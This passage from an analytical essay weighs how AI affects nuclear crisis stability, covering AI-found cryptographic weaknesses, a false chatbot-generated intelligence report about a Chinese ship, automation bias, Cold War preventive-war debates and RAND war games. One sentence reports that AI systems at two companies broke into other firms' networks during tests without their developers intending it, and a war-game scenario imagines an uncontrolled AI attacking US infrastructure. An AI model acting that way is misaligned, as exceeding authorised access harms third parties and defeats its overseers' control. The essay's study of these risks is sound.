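Intruders can make a crisis more dangerous even if they never sabotage anything. Spies and saboteurs need much the same access, so a government that finds foreign code in its command network can't easily tell what the code is for. In peacetime it would probably assume espionage and remove the code, but during a war over Taiwan it might assume that missiles would soon follow. In the earlier crisis model, such a discovery raises $q$, the estimated chance that the rival will strike. If AI makes break-ins easier, governments will probably find such code more often.

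### What AI systems did in 2026

In July 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method of producing digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University had designed HAWK to resist even quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one researcher and the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the weakness in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly \$100,000. Leiden University also describes the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

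The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on managing the project. Several copies of the model did the mathematics. One copy dismissed the central idea as infeasible before another showed how to make it work. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points, and the idea was to exploit a symmetry in that lattice. Mathematicians had already proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would allow an attack, but did not know whether this was possible for HAWK.

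The expected work of recovering a secret key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive.

Anthropic also attacked weakened versions of several ciphers, which scramble messages so that only someone with the key can read them. These ciphers repeat a scrambling step, called a round, many times, and researchers often practise on versions with fewer rounds.

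| Cipher | Rounds in the full version | Rounds in the version attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but still impractical |
| LEA | 24 | 13 | Recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 32 | 6 | Practical recovery of the full key |

None of these results breaks a system in use. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls the AES attack a small advance but takes the HAWK attack more seriously, because it required no fundamentally new mathematics. Specialists already had the tools but had not applied them thoroughly enough. The cryptographer doubts that HAWK will now become a standard. Other codes may have similar weaknesses, and the models are improving quickly. Anthropic says that the models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

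Intruders often get into a network through programming errors, without breaking any encryption. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview could find and exploit such errors in almost every program its researchers tried, including several major cryptographic libraries. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into other companies' networks during internal tests in the summer of 2026, without their developers intending it.

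### Who should learn of a weakness first

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, a month before publishing it, and gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of its findings. Publication put no one at risk because nobody was using HAWK. Anthropic writes that researchers should also consider what to do if a model finds a weakness in a code that people already rely on. It thinks academia, government and industry all need to help answer that question, and it plans to continue its own experiments.

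Giving one government early access also creates a problem between nuclear powers. The US National Security Agency protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so China can't tell whether the US would keep a serious weakness secret only until everyone had fixed it or save it to use against China. Publishing the weakness would let China fix its systems, but it would also help criminals attack anyone slower to fix theirs.

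### From laboratory results to nuclear networks

HAWK was a proposal not yet in use, and its designers had published the details so that experts could attack it. The networks that carry nuclear orders are secret, so an attacker would have to learn how they work before looking for flaws.

A defender can also air-gap its computers, which means keeping them physically disconnected from outside networks. Fearon lists this among the defences in Kreps and colleagues. The protection is imperfect. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. But somebody had to carry it in, and an AI that is very good at finding software flaws would still need a person or a supplier with access to the right building.

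Even an attacker who broke the encryption might not be able to forge a launch order. Nuclear forces can check orders against random codes that officials printed on paper and handed out beforehand. Because the codes are random, they have no mathematical structure for an AI to exploit. A code of eight characters, each a letter or digit, has about 2.8 trillion possibilities, so a forger with one attempt would be more likely to succeed by stealing the paper than by guessing.

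Armed forces can distribute secret keys in the same way and so use symmetric ciphers such as AES, where both ends share a key. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* describes these ciphers as much sturdier than public-key systems, which let people communicate securely without first sharing a secret but depend on a handful of mathematical problems. AI has more room to make progress against those problems because few people have studied them closely.

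Paper codes protect orders from forgery but not from interruption, since an attacker could jam the radio or shut down the transmitter. The main protection against interruption is redundancy. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of cutting each independent link. The chance of cutting every link is 59% with five links, but 35% with ten. If every link runs the same software, one flaw could disable them all, so it makes sense to keep old radios that share nothing with newer equipment. Fearon's argument about alternative ways of delivering nuclear weapons relies on the same kind of redundancy.

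The attacker would also struggle to test its plan. Researchers could easily check the HAWK attack by running it against a weakened version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovered the key, but they could check the AES attack only on paper. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. An AI's plan for silencing a foreign command network would be even harder to check, because a trial on the real network could expose the plan.

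Current AI therefore probably could not reliably stop a large nuclear power from sending launch orders. Early-warning computers may be more vulnerable than launch links, because they need a constant supply of data from outside, and paper codes cannot authenticate every radar reading. A state is also less protected if it has only a few links or has bought similar equipment for all of them.

### How much AI helps defenders

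The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that the same AI system may help defenders identify weaknesses and help attackers exploit them faster. *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, leaves open how far AI will reduce the resources needed for cyber attacks. It connects the answer to how much resilience and redundancy states will need.

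The defender of a nuclear network starts with some advantages. It has the source code and the equipment, so it can let an AI attack a copy, watch what happens and repair the original. It can also examine new designs before adopting them, as happened with HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* argues that the timing is good, because the world is already replacing its public-key cryptography to prepare for quantum computers.

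Anthropic writes that AI already finds software errors faster than people can assess and fix them. Suppose a rival and the owner of a command network discover the same flaw at the same time. If the rival needs one month to build an attack and the owner needs six months to test and install a repair, the network will be vulnerable for five months. The owner may be afraid to rush the repair, because a faulty update could cut its own links.

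AI is therefore most likely to favour defenders if they can use models about as good as the attackers'. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying and restricting broad access to AI abilities that favour attackers, while strengthening AI for cyber defence. That is sensible protection against criminals, but between nuclear powers it may leave one side unable to find flaws in its own systems that the other side knows about. Nuclear deterrence would be more stable if Russia and China could repair their own command links. By Schelling's reasoning, the United States would gain from helping them do so, though it is unlikely to help.

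### The false report about a Chinese ship

A government can also receive a false warning without a cyber attack. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

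The analyst behind the report worked for a special operations command and had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, citing CNN's sources, reports that the chatbot combined classified data with public information and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The sources said the analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to turn the answer into a formal report, and sent it up the chain of command. It looked like any other report, and commanders treated it as accurate.

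US armed personnel were preparing to board a ship, and military planes were in the air, according to a CNN article excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage.

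One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

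### What one case can show

The incident shows that an AI error can get past an analyst and several commanders and set a military operation in motion, but not how often this happens. CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred before, but nobody has published how many reports analysts write with AI, or how the error rate in those reports compares with the rate in reports written without it.

People have made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. In 2026 the chatbot may mainly have produced a wrong conclusion quickly and made it look professional. "AI gets you to a bad idea faster," one person told CNN, as quoted in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (Torres,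 2026).

The claim that the report almost started a war is one anonymous source's judgement. Boarding the ship would probably have caused a serious dispute with China, but both governments would have had to make several more bad decisions before they were at war, and more still before anyone considered nuclear weapons.

Officers who see signs of a missile launch look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor, whereas the ship report seems to have depended on one chatbot's answer. But leaders facing a nuclear alarm might have only a few minutes, while the officials who stopped the boarding had time to re-examine the evidence.

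### Why people believe the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's information and analysis over one's own judgement. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that leaders under stress are vulnerable to it, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. It adds that a commander in a hurry might choose from an AI-written list of options and never consider a response the list left out.

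Recent experiments suggest that inattention is only part of the problem. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, an American business school, in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence. These findings are more relevant to an analyst using a chatbot to meet a deadline than to officers handling nuclear alarms, whom the studies did not test and whose training and procedures may make them more sceptical.

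Military organisations can make the problem worse by demanding speed. TechSpot reports that analysts face growing pressure to issue reports faster by using AI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel, but different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards. CNN's sources said there were no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets.

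The Maven Smart System, the main AI platform for American military operations, could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to the reporter Katrina Manson (cited in GZERO Media, 2026). If a headquarters had 100 working hours a day for checking targets, it could spend six minutes on each of 1,000 but only 72 seconds on each of 5,000. Commanders would still make every final decision, but they would be much less likely to notice a mistake.

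Misplaced trust in an AI warning is especially dangerous when the event it warns of is rare. Suppose that on any given day of a crisis there is a one in 1,000 chance that the rival is preparing a nuclear strike. An AI system detects 99% of real preparations and raises a false alarm on 1% of other days. Over 100,000 days it would produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm would mean only a 9% chance that the rival was preparing a strike. In the crisis model, a leader who understood this would hold back even if the threshold for striking first had fallen to 20%, while a leader who took "99% accurate" to mean "99% certain" would strike even at a threshold of 95%.

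A second system with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to the first's. It would confirm about 98 of the 99 correct alarms but only 10 of the 999 false ones, so an alarm from both would mean a 91% chance of a real attack. If the second system processed the first one's answer, it could confirm every false alarm, and the chance would remain 9%. The analyst who reported on the Chinese ship used AI a second time, but only to improve the presentation.

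*Converging Risks* recommends independent review and audit logs for AI systems that are used in military decisions or connected with nuclear weapons, along with tests of how people actually use them. A clear label on AI-generated conclusions would also have given commanders a reason to check the ship report sooner. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would not be enough to prevent this kind of error. Humans made every decision in the ship case up to the last checks, but they based those decisions on a false report.

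## The historical record: nuclear powers that feared being overtaken or disarmed

Several governments since 1945 have believed that a rival was about to catch up with them or take away their power to retaliate, and some of their officials wanted to attack first. Historians can now read many of the records of these debates. In each case, leaders had to judge how bad the future would be if they waited, what force could achieve and how the other side might retaliate.

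### The American monopoly and the first Soviet bombs

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its planners expected the Soviet Union to build its own within several years, and they feared a nuclear Pearl Harbor. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that many officers thought no defence could stop every bomber, so the surest protection was to destroy enemy bombers before they took off. In December 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific advised the government to be ready to attack before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to President Truman with the paragraphs containing this advice in brackets, and told him that such a change in policy was a political decision for him to make.

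Some American officials argued openly for preventive war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in Boston that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force dismissed him.

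Truman rejected the idea. He wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", and many Americans thought their country should never strike first. There were also practical doubts. A 1949 study described by Gentile concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the Soviet people behind the war. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore deter an attack before it had an atomic bomb.

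The small size of the American stockpile also limited the value of its nuclear monopoly. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and by the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of its own. A country that is first to build a powerful AI might have the same problem if its rivals catch up before it has turned its lead into weapons.

The argument over preventive war continued after the Soviet test of 1949. *Winged Defiance*, a study of the Air Force in the early Cold War, finds that support for preventive war persisted in the service long after Anderson's dismissal. It peaked in 1954 with Project Control, a preventive war strategy that the Air War College devised and the State Department declined to take up. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote privately to his Secretary of State that an endless and ruinous arms race might oblige the country to consider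 starting a war at the best moment it could choose. But in August 1954 he told reporters that preventive war was ridiculous and unthinkable, according to *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War*, a newspaper report preserved in Papers Past.

A secret draft policy by the National Security Council (1954) explains the rejection. According to the draft, the Soviet Union could already seriously damage the United States and would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow within about five years. Only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop its nuclear forces from growing, and neither the United States nor its main allies would accept starting a war to do so. A bracketed passage warns that Soviet leaders might attack first if they concluded that Washington was bent on war, the reciprocal fear that Schelling analysed four years later. The draft predicts a period of mutual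 deterrence in which war could still result from miscalculation or from a technological breakthrough that led Soviet leaders to believe they could destroy the United States without effective retaliation.

### China's programme in 1963 and 1964

A later National Security Council report ruled out preventive war against China as well as the Soviet Union. Yet the Kennedy and Johnson administrations spent years considering a more limited attack on China's nuclear sites. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), a 1960 intelligence estimate warned that China's "arrogant self-confidence" might lead it to miscalculate risks, and that such mistakes would be more dangerous if it had a bomb. A Pentagon report quoted in The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* told officials to think in terms of 100 million possible deaths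 whenever a serious conflict with China threatened.

Kennedy's advisers considered bombing raids and covert paramilitary operations against China's nuclear programme, and discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs studied military options that included American nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. American officials also asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but Moscow was not interested.

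Some officials were less alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb. According to a State Department study of October 1963, described in a later National Security Archive collection, its direct military value would lie mainly in deterring attacks on Chinese territory. If that was right, the United States would lose some freedom of action in Asia, but its survival would not be at risk.

The attackers would also have had trouble choosing targets. Burr and Richelson report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that Kennedy's government began a huge intelligence effort against the Chinese programme. Even so, analysts conceded in a July 1963 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, that they still had substantial gaps in their information and could not judge the programme's present state. They expected China's first bomb to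 use plutonium. When China tested it on 16 October 1964, the fallout showed that it had used enriched uranium, which came from a different kind of plant. A raid that destroyed only the suspected plutonium works would not have stopped the test.

A month earlier, Johnson's senior advisers had decided that they would prefer a Chinese nuclear test to an unprovoked American attack. In his record of the meeting, Bundy wrote that if the United States were already fighting China for some other reason, it would look closely at striking the nuclear sites. This supports the argument that an attack on a rival's AI is more likely during a war over Taiwan than in peacetime.

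The worst predictions about China did not come true. Its arsenal stayed small for decades, and in 1972 President Nixon flew to Beijing to improve relations.

### Soviet threats against China in 1969

By 1969 the Soviet Union felt threatened by China. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and fighting along the border continued into August. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and had perhaps a few dozen nuclear weapons, but few ways to deliver them. The Soviet Union had thousands of weapons, so the Soviets could still hope to destroy China's force before it grew.

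In August 1969 a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. Other Soviet officials asked communist governments in Eastern Europe similar questions. In September a journalist with KGB connections suggested in a London newspaper that such an attack was possible. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. Border talks between the two countries began on 20 October.

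Historians still disagree about whether Moscow meant to attack or only wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating. If the threat was a bluff, it worked, but it also set off a nuclear alert that might have looked to Soviet officers like preparation for war. If the threat was real, Moscow had several reasons to hold back. A few Chinese bombs might have survived, Washington had made its opposition clear, and even a successful raid could have led to a long land war against the world's most populous country. The evidence does not show how much each reason mattered, so the episode is weaker evidence that small arsenals deter attack than it may appear.

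### Star Wars and the war scare of 1983

The closest precedent for AI that cancels a nuclear deterrent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied that the United States was trying to disarm the Soviet Union. He feared that Washington could strike first and use the shield to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Reagan offered to share the technology, but he faced a commitment problem because he could not make the promise credible. At a summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told him that he could not believe the offer from a country that would not even share dairy equipment.

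The Soviet government did not attack the United States over Reagan's proposed missile shield. It paid for research into weapons of its own, worked on cheaper ways to get past a shield and tried to limit the programme by treaty. It had time for this because the shield was many years away. Soviet scientists also gradually became confident that countermeasures would work. The United States never built the system Reagan had described.

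Other developments frightened Moscow more in the short term. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed these could reach Moscow in under ten minutes. Since 1981 the KGB had been running Operation RYaN, a programme to collect signs of a surprise attack, such as lights burning late in Western defence ministries. A 1990 review for the US president describes a KGB computer model that rated Soviet power on a scale where the United States was set at 100. Soviet officials reportedly considered about 60 adequate, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. A government that used an AI forecast in the same way could become alarmed by a precise figure based on doubtful data.

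In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If he had recommended raising it, each side might have seen the other's precautions as confirmation of its fears.

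American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. The 1990 review instead concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used papers from the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies to argue that the Soviet side knew Able Archer was an exercise, followed it closely and did not expect an attack. He also argued that RYaN was still being set up at the time.

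Miles is probably right that the world was not minutes from nuclear war. There is no evidence that the Soviet leadership considered launching missiles that week, and the alert covered only part of its forces. But many of the top-level Soviet records remain closed, and historians cannot establish from allied governments' papers what a sick and isolated Andropov believed. The 1990 review shows how little American officials knew about the effect of their own exercise. They took more than six years to reach the review's conclusion, while a government in a real crisis would have to judge within hours.

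### Attacks on states without the bomb

Governments have been less restrained when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel, which has never admitted to having them, has attacked nuclear sites in three countries.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not hit back. Saddam Hussein still wanted a bomb, and he expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium instead. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of pre-emptive and preventive attacks, observes that no state would make its programme such an easy target again, and that ending a nuclear threat for good usually requires replacing the government behind it.

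In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it because American intelligence had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme to go with the reactor. Israel kept silent for years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. The Syrian government denied that there had been a reactor and cleared the site. Sabotage of a rival's AI would be harder to keep quiet if it destroyed a large data centre, because thousands of employees and customers would notice the loss.

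Iran was a larger and better-prepared target. It had spread its enrichment plants over several sites and put one of them, Fordow, deep inside a mountain. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and the United States bombed Fordow and two other sites. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, although American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb. After the strikes, international inspectors could not verify where that uranium was. The strikes did not settle the dispute, and by the spring of 2026 the United States was at war with Iran again.

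### Which programmes come under attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for a general pattern, since individual cases might mislead. They statistically compared cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered doing so, with pairs of states where neither had happened. The target states did not yet have nuclear weapons.

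An attack, or serious thought of one, was more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Past fighting and differing interests reflect hostility between the two states, while the effect of autocracy may reflect a fear that no domestic opposition would restrain the new nuclear power.

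All three factors apply to some degree to how Washington sees Beijing. The two countries fought in Korea, China is an autocracy and their interests conflict over Taiwan. Based on the study's results, the United States would therefore be fairly likely to consider attacking a Chinese programme that it feared. But the results do not show how likely an attack would be, because the main measure counts serious plans as well as attacks, and because China now has nuclear weapons that its 1964 government lacked.

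The main Cold War cases and the recent attacks show how much retaliation mattered.

| Target | Usable nuclear weapons | Other ways to retaliate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | None | Invade Western Europe | No attack |
| Soviet Union, 1949–54 | A growing number | Invade Western Europe | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | None | Wider war in Asia | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Perhaps a few dozen | Long land war | Threats, then talks |
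| Iraq, 1981 | None | Few, while at war with Iran | Israel bombed a reactor |
| Syria, 2007 | None | Missiles, which it did not use | Israel bombed a reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | None | Missiles and armed allies | Israel and the US bombed several sites |

No state in the table bombed the nuclear sites of a country that already had usable nuclear weapons. The closest case was Cuba in 1962, when Kennedy considered bombing the Soviet nuclear missiles that the United States had found there. His military advisers told him they could destroy at most 90 per cent of the missiles they knew about, and he chose a naval blockade. RAND treats the ability to destroy every weapon as a likely minimum requirement for such an attack.

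The table also shows that a state can sometimes deter an attack without nuclear weapons. North Korea did so in 1994, when President Clinton considered bombing its main reactor complex but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul. China and the United States can each do enormous damage by conventional means, so either government would have to fear conventional as well as nuclear retaliation if it attacked the other's AI.

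RAND adds that preventive attacks usually hurt the attacker politically, because other governments often do not share its alarm. Israel decided not to strike first in October 1973 partly for this reason, though it expected striking first to help militarily. A government that bombed data centres to prevent a superintelligence nobody else had seen would probably find its attack even harder to justify.

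### How AI differs from a bomb

Nuclear powers had clearer evidence of a rival's progress than states in an AI race might have. In 1949 American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it until they saw further evidence. The essay suggests that a comparable way to detect superintelligence is unlikely, and that people may recognise it only gradually. A rival that saw no obvious moment to attack might also be unable to rule out having already missed it, and governments tend to assume what they fear in such uncertainty, as the KGB did in 1983.

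Nuclear and AI programmes also differ. The Modern War Institute contrasts the isolated government scientists who built the first bombs with the private companies that now lead AI development, some of which publish their models for anyone to use. Katzke and Futerman think a government project to build superintelligence would look quite different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy. But leading companies now use their computers both to train new models and to serve paying customers. Osirak had few civilian uses that Iraqis would have missed, whereas an attack on the largest AI data centres could interrupt services that businesses and hospitals use every day. That would make the attack more damaging and retaliation more likely.

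Nuclear programmes also gave rivals time to adjust. Mao ordered work on a bomb in 1955, the United States knew about it by 1959, and China tested the bomb in 1964. American officials therefore had five years to argue, gather intelligence and realise that they could tolerate a nuclear-armed China. A rival facing rapidly improving AI might have only the weeks or months that Brundage fears. The Modern War Institute counters, citing research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, that general technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them often matters more than who invents them. This argument is less reassuring about cyber attacks.

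An even larger difference is what leaders feared. A Chinese bomb would give China a deterrent without taking away America's. The same was true of the Soviet bomb, at least until the Soviet Union could hope to disarm the United States. An AI that made retaliation impossible would leave the loser at the winner's mercy. American restraint in 1964 is therefore only partial evidence of how China or Russia would behave if they expected to lose their deterrent.

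Star Wars, the American missile-defence programme, is a better guide because Moscow did fear losing its deterrent, and it responded with countermeasures and diplomacy. But even this case is reassuring mainly about slow and visible programmes. Soviet leaders could watch the Americans test parts of the system and estimate how long it would take to build. They might have chosen differently if they had believed in 1983 that a secret defence would be ready by the end of the year.

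### Wars that did not happen

The absence of an attack between nuclear powers is good news, but it is a small sample. Suppose that four scares between nuclear-armed rivals (the early 1950s, 1962, 1969 and 1983) each carried the same risk $p$ of nuclear war, independently of the others. The chance that all four would pass without one is

$$(1-p)^4$$

Suppose four crises each had an independent chance $p$ of ending in nuclear war. The chance that all four ended without one was 96% if $p$ was 1%, and still 41% if $p$ was 20%. The peaceful record is therefore consistent with either very reliable deterrence or luck. Historians can narrow the range of plausible values for $p$ by studying how close leaders came to war, but only for crises that left documents and survivors. A full-scale nuclear war in 1962 would have left fewer people to study the record.

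The surviving documents are a biased sample. A government that never considered attacking leaves no file about it, so a list of known plans omits many rivals that never planned a preventive war. Other plans may still be secret. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, recorded in his diary that a White House meeting in June 1963 touched on an "accidental drop" of a bomb on China's nuclear sites. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows that the State Department's published history left that passage out. Plans on paper can also exaggerate the danger, because armed forces prepare for many wars that their leaders do not intend to start.

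Other factors may also explain some of the restraint attributed to nuclear weapons. The states that built these weapons were often large or had powerful allies, and would have been hard to attack anyway. Israel bombed Iraq and Syria when it expected little retaliation, so comparing them with China mixes the effects of nuclear weapons and size. Cuba helps separate the two because the United States could easily have overpowered the island, yet Kennedy hesitated largely because some missiles might survive an air strike.

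## War games and simulated crises

There is no historical record of a government deciding what to do about a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so researchers have asked officials and analysts to play the part of such a government in war games. More recently, they have used AI models as players. Players face no real consequences for a wrong move, but their arguments can show which beliefs push people towards attack.

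### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, people take on roles and discuss how they would handle an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND series called Day After AGI. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the president's national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they argue about what the president should do. A second briefing then changes the situation, usually for the worse. Notetakers record what the players disagreed about and what they wished the government had prepared.

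RAND chose this method because nobody yet knows which factors will matter most in an AGI crisis. A game can reveal an option that planners had missed, or show that two people who accept the same facts want opposite things. It can't measure the probability of war. If players recommended an attack in three runs out of six, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%, even if the players were a random sample of future leaders. The scenario also assumes that the crisis happens. If such a crisis had a 5% chance and half of all governments would attack in it, the overall risk of an attack would be 2.5%.

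The players in these games are not a random sample. The 50 people who took part in four runs of one RAND scenario were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts, 15 of them junior.

### What RAND's players recommended

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence agencies first tell the players that China has begun a \$200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its own system has passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for support.

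The players disagreed mainly about what being first to AGI would bring. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and wanted it so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. A player's view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. This agrees with Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the technology itself. However, "aggressive" covered measures to speed up American AI as well as measures to hold China back, so the result isn't evidence that these players would have bombed a data centre.

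The players also questioned whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the company really had AGI, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

In Robot Insurgency, the scenario with the 50 players, a cyber attack takes over vehicles, drones and robots across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the right response depends on the answer. Players said that if China had done it, the attack would be an act of war, and the United States would need to respond forcefully enough to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If an uncontrolled AI had done it, the United States would need China's help at once to stop the AI from spreading. The government could hardly do both. While the attacker was unknown, fear of further attacks made players favour more aggressive action.

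In the second turn, the players learn that the culprit was an uncontrolled AI. A government that had acted on an early suspicion of China would by then be confronting a nuclear power over something China hadn't done, and would have lost the partner it most needed. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending military command links and isolating suspect data centres.

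Girven, a RAND researcher, mentions another scenario in the series, Cyber Surprise, in which players faced a Chinese lead in AI for cyber attack and reportedly favoured acquiring the rival's model or disrupting it. The largest published set of runs has less to do with deterrence. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, involving 119 people, about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

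### Giving different groups different facts

RAND's exercises can't show that believing in a first-mover advantage makes people aggressive, because the players brought their beliefs with them. Someone who already distrusts China may be drawn to both the belief and a tough response. In an experimental war game, the organisers give groups different information and compare how the groups act. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) discusses this method as a way to study how AI advice might affect a nuclear crisis.

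The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider devised a war game in 2018 that Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes as a model of a fast-moving nuclear conflict. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer published results from 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams had a secret way into the rival's nuclear command network, and some learned that their own network might be vulnerable.

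Teams that feared for their own command network showed no immediate urge to use nuclear weapons before they lost them. Teams with a cyber weapon were more dangerous, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams created a slower danger, because some wanted to automate launches or let lower-ranking officers order them. This evidence suggests that overconfidence is a more immediate threat than fear, but the players had to worry only about their command network. Leaders who thought a superintelligence had located all their submarines might be more frightened.

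### Two games with opposite lessons

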